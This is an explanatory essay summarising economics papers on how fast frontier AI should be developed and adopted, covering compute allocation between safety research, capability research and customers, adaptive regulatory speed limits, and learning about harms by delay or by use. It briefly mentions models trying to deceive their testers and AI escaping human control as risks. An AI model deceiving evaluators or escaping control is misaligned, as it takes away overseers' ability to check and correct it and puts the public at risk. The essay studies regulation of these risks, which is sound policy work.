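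The plan reduces services much less if the government can rule out productivity below the assumed level. The company then learns for only 7.5 months. During the replay, it uses 21 percent of its computing power for capability research, 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. Services over five years fall by 4.1 percent, although customers still lose about half of the first two years' value. The remaining risk is 8 percent.

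*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, examines whether additional safety research should take computing power from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the development schedule unchanged, while taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models.

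Where the computing power should come from depends on how much customers gain when development ends and capability research no longer needs its chips. If customers could then use more than 63.5 percent of all computing power, they would lose a great deal from delay, so they should give up some of their share now. Below that level, some should also come from capability research.

In the main example, customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff. This allows enough safety research to cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, with most of the extra effort coming early. The remaining risk is far higher than under learn-then-replay, but the company keeps its customers and stays on schedule.

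The answer may be different for a real company. Gan reports that, by one reading of Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that were capability research, taking computing power from research would delay development relatively little, and less than taking it from customers. But some of it went to other internal uses. Anthropic also says it buys most of its computing power under multi-year commitments, so a company's supply might keep growing for a while after its income fell.

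### Judgements behind the numbers

Gan's calculations use forecasters' judgements as inputs, not measurements. The AI Futures Project gave the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk "for the sake of example", after working on its proposals for less than a week. It also guessed that a good risk cap could lower the probability of catastrophe to about 40 percent.

Gan derived the productivity of safety research from that last guess. He treated the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a year's pause at the start of the takeoff, then calculated how productive research would have to be to cause it. If the guess had been 60 percent, the same method would give a productivity less than half as high, and no rule could meet both his risk ceiling and his deadline. Whether both can be met therefore depends on a number that was offered only as an illustration.

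Other assumptions matter less. If the full-speed risk is 10 percent instead of 75 and the ceiling falls in proportion, the productivity limits stay at 0.57 and 0.69. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, they fall to 0.50 and 0.59. But in that case learn-then-replay loses 43 percent of five-year services, because customers have to wait four years.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is at lowering the hazard. Researchers can count how often a model tries to deceive its testers before and after a new kind of training. But to work out how much an improvement lowers the hazard, they would also need to know how often such behaviour leads to a catastrophe, which they cannot learn from past cases. Even a rough lower limit on productivity would help, because a government confident that productivity is at least 0.69 could make both promises.

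Unlike the race models, which include a rival's response, Gan's model represents the rival only as the 12-month deadline, which stays the same whatever the rival does. The project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped development, because it would have less to copy. Learn-then-replay takes that entire year, so China would catch up just as American development resumed.

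### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Gan's regulator commits to a rule before knowing how well safety research works. In another model, the regulator adjusts the rule as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish two ways of learning whether a technology is dangerous:

- Learning by doing means developing it further or using it more widely and seeing what happens. The risk is that nobody can undo the step if the results are bad.
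- Learning by waiting means leaving the technology at its present level while evidence builds up. The cost is that its benefits arrive later.

In the model, a regulator oversees a company that is keener to proceed than society is, either because it doesn't bear all the harm or it receives an outsized share of the gains. The company may also know things that the regulator doesn't.

An invented example shows why the company needs a limit. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. With full use, society gains 10 a year if the system is safe and loses 30 a year if it is dangerous, so immediate release has an expected value of −10 a year. Waiting a year would reveal which it is. If society then releases the system only if it is safe, the expected gain in the second year is 5. But a company that bears none of the harm expects to gain 5 a year from immediate release. Waiting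 would only delay that gain by a year, so the company has no reason to wait. A regulator could forbid use for the first year and lift the limit if the evidence showed that the system was safe.

An adaptive speed limit applies this idea to many small steps. The regulator works out how fast it would proceed if it controlled the technology itself, using only the evidence it has. It sets that speed as the maximum and revises it as new evidence arrives. The company may go more slowly without penalty.

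Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result. If the company knows nothing more than the regulator and goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets what the regulator planned. If the company goes more slowly, it must have bad news or expect to learn something worth waiting for. Since the company is more eager to go ahead than society is, any reason good enough to slow it down is good enough for society too. The company's private knowledge can therefore make the result better than the regulator planned, but not worse.

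When a technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is also the only one among the rules with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. A company that expected the regulator to replace the rule might speed up or slow down to influence the next one.

But the theorem doesn't determine how fast AI should advance. To set the limit, the regulator needs to know the odds of danger and how quickly evidence will arrive. The model has only one company and no foreign rival. Another rule might also do better on average, despite a poorer worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that their results still hold if waiting also gives researchers time to make a dangerous technology safe. The rate at which they could do so is again the productivity of safety research.

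In a related earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) found that fixed quotas protected the regulator from the most harmful way a company might learn, but that a regulator who could also learn did better by adjusting the quotas. This is a reason to employ regulators who understand the technology, since an adjustable limit has little advantage if nobody in government can interpret the evidence.

### Learning from delay or from use

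Economists also disagree about how quickly society should adopt AI while still learning about its harms. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the risks over time and find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

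Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that changing course is easier before many industries depend on a technology. Companies tend to adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the harm from misuse. Acemoglu and Lensman found that taxes alone would not correct this well, and suggested combining a tax with rules that at first allow AI only in low-risk sectors.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. If regulators discover harms only when people use AI, they learn little from delay. Faster adoption is then generally better, because problems appear sooner and regulators can respond.

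Each argument suits a different kind of harm. A hospital may discover only after using an AI scheduling system that it neglects some patients, and the hospital can then correct the system or switch it off. Wider use is a good way to find such faults if it starts with a few users and the hospital keeps good records. Relying on wider use to discover that an AI can escape human control is far more dangerous, because people may not be able to respond afterwards. Gans's argument is therefore stronger for spreading existing AI than for developing much more capable systems, and a government could encourage the first while limiting the speed of the second.

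If a speed limit changes with the evidence and companies cannot predict how, they may invest less in useful products as well as dangerous ones. The journal version, Gans (2024), cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by announcing in advance which test results would raise or lower the limit.
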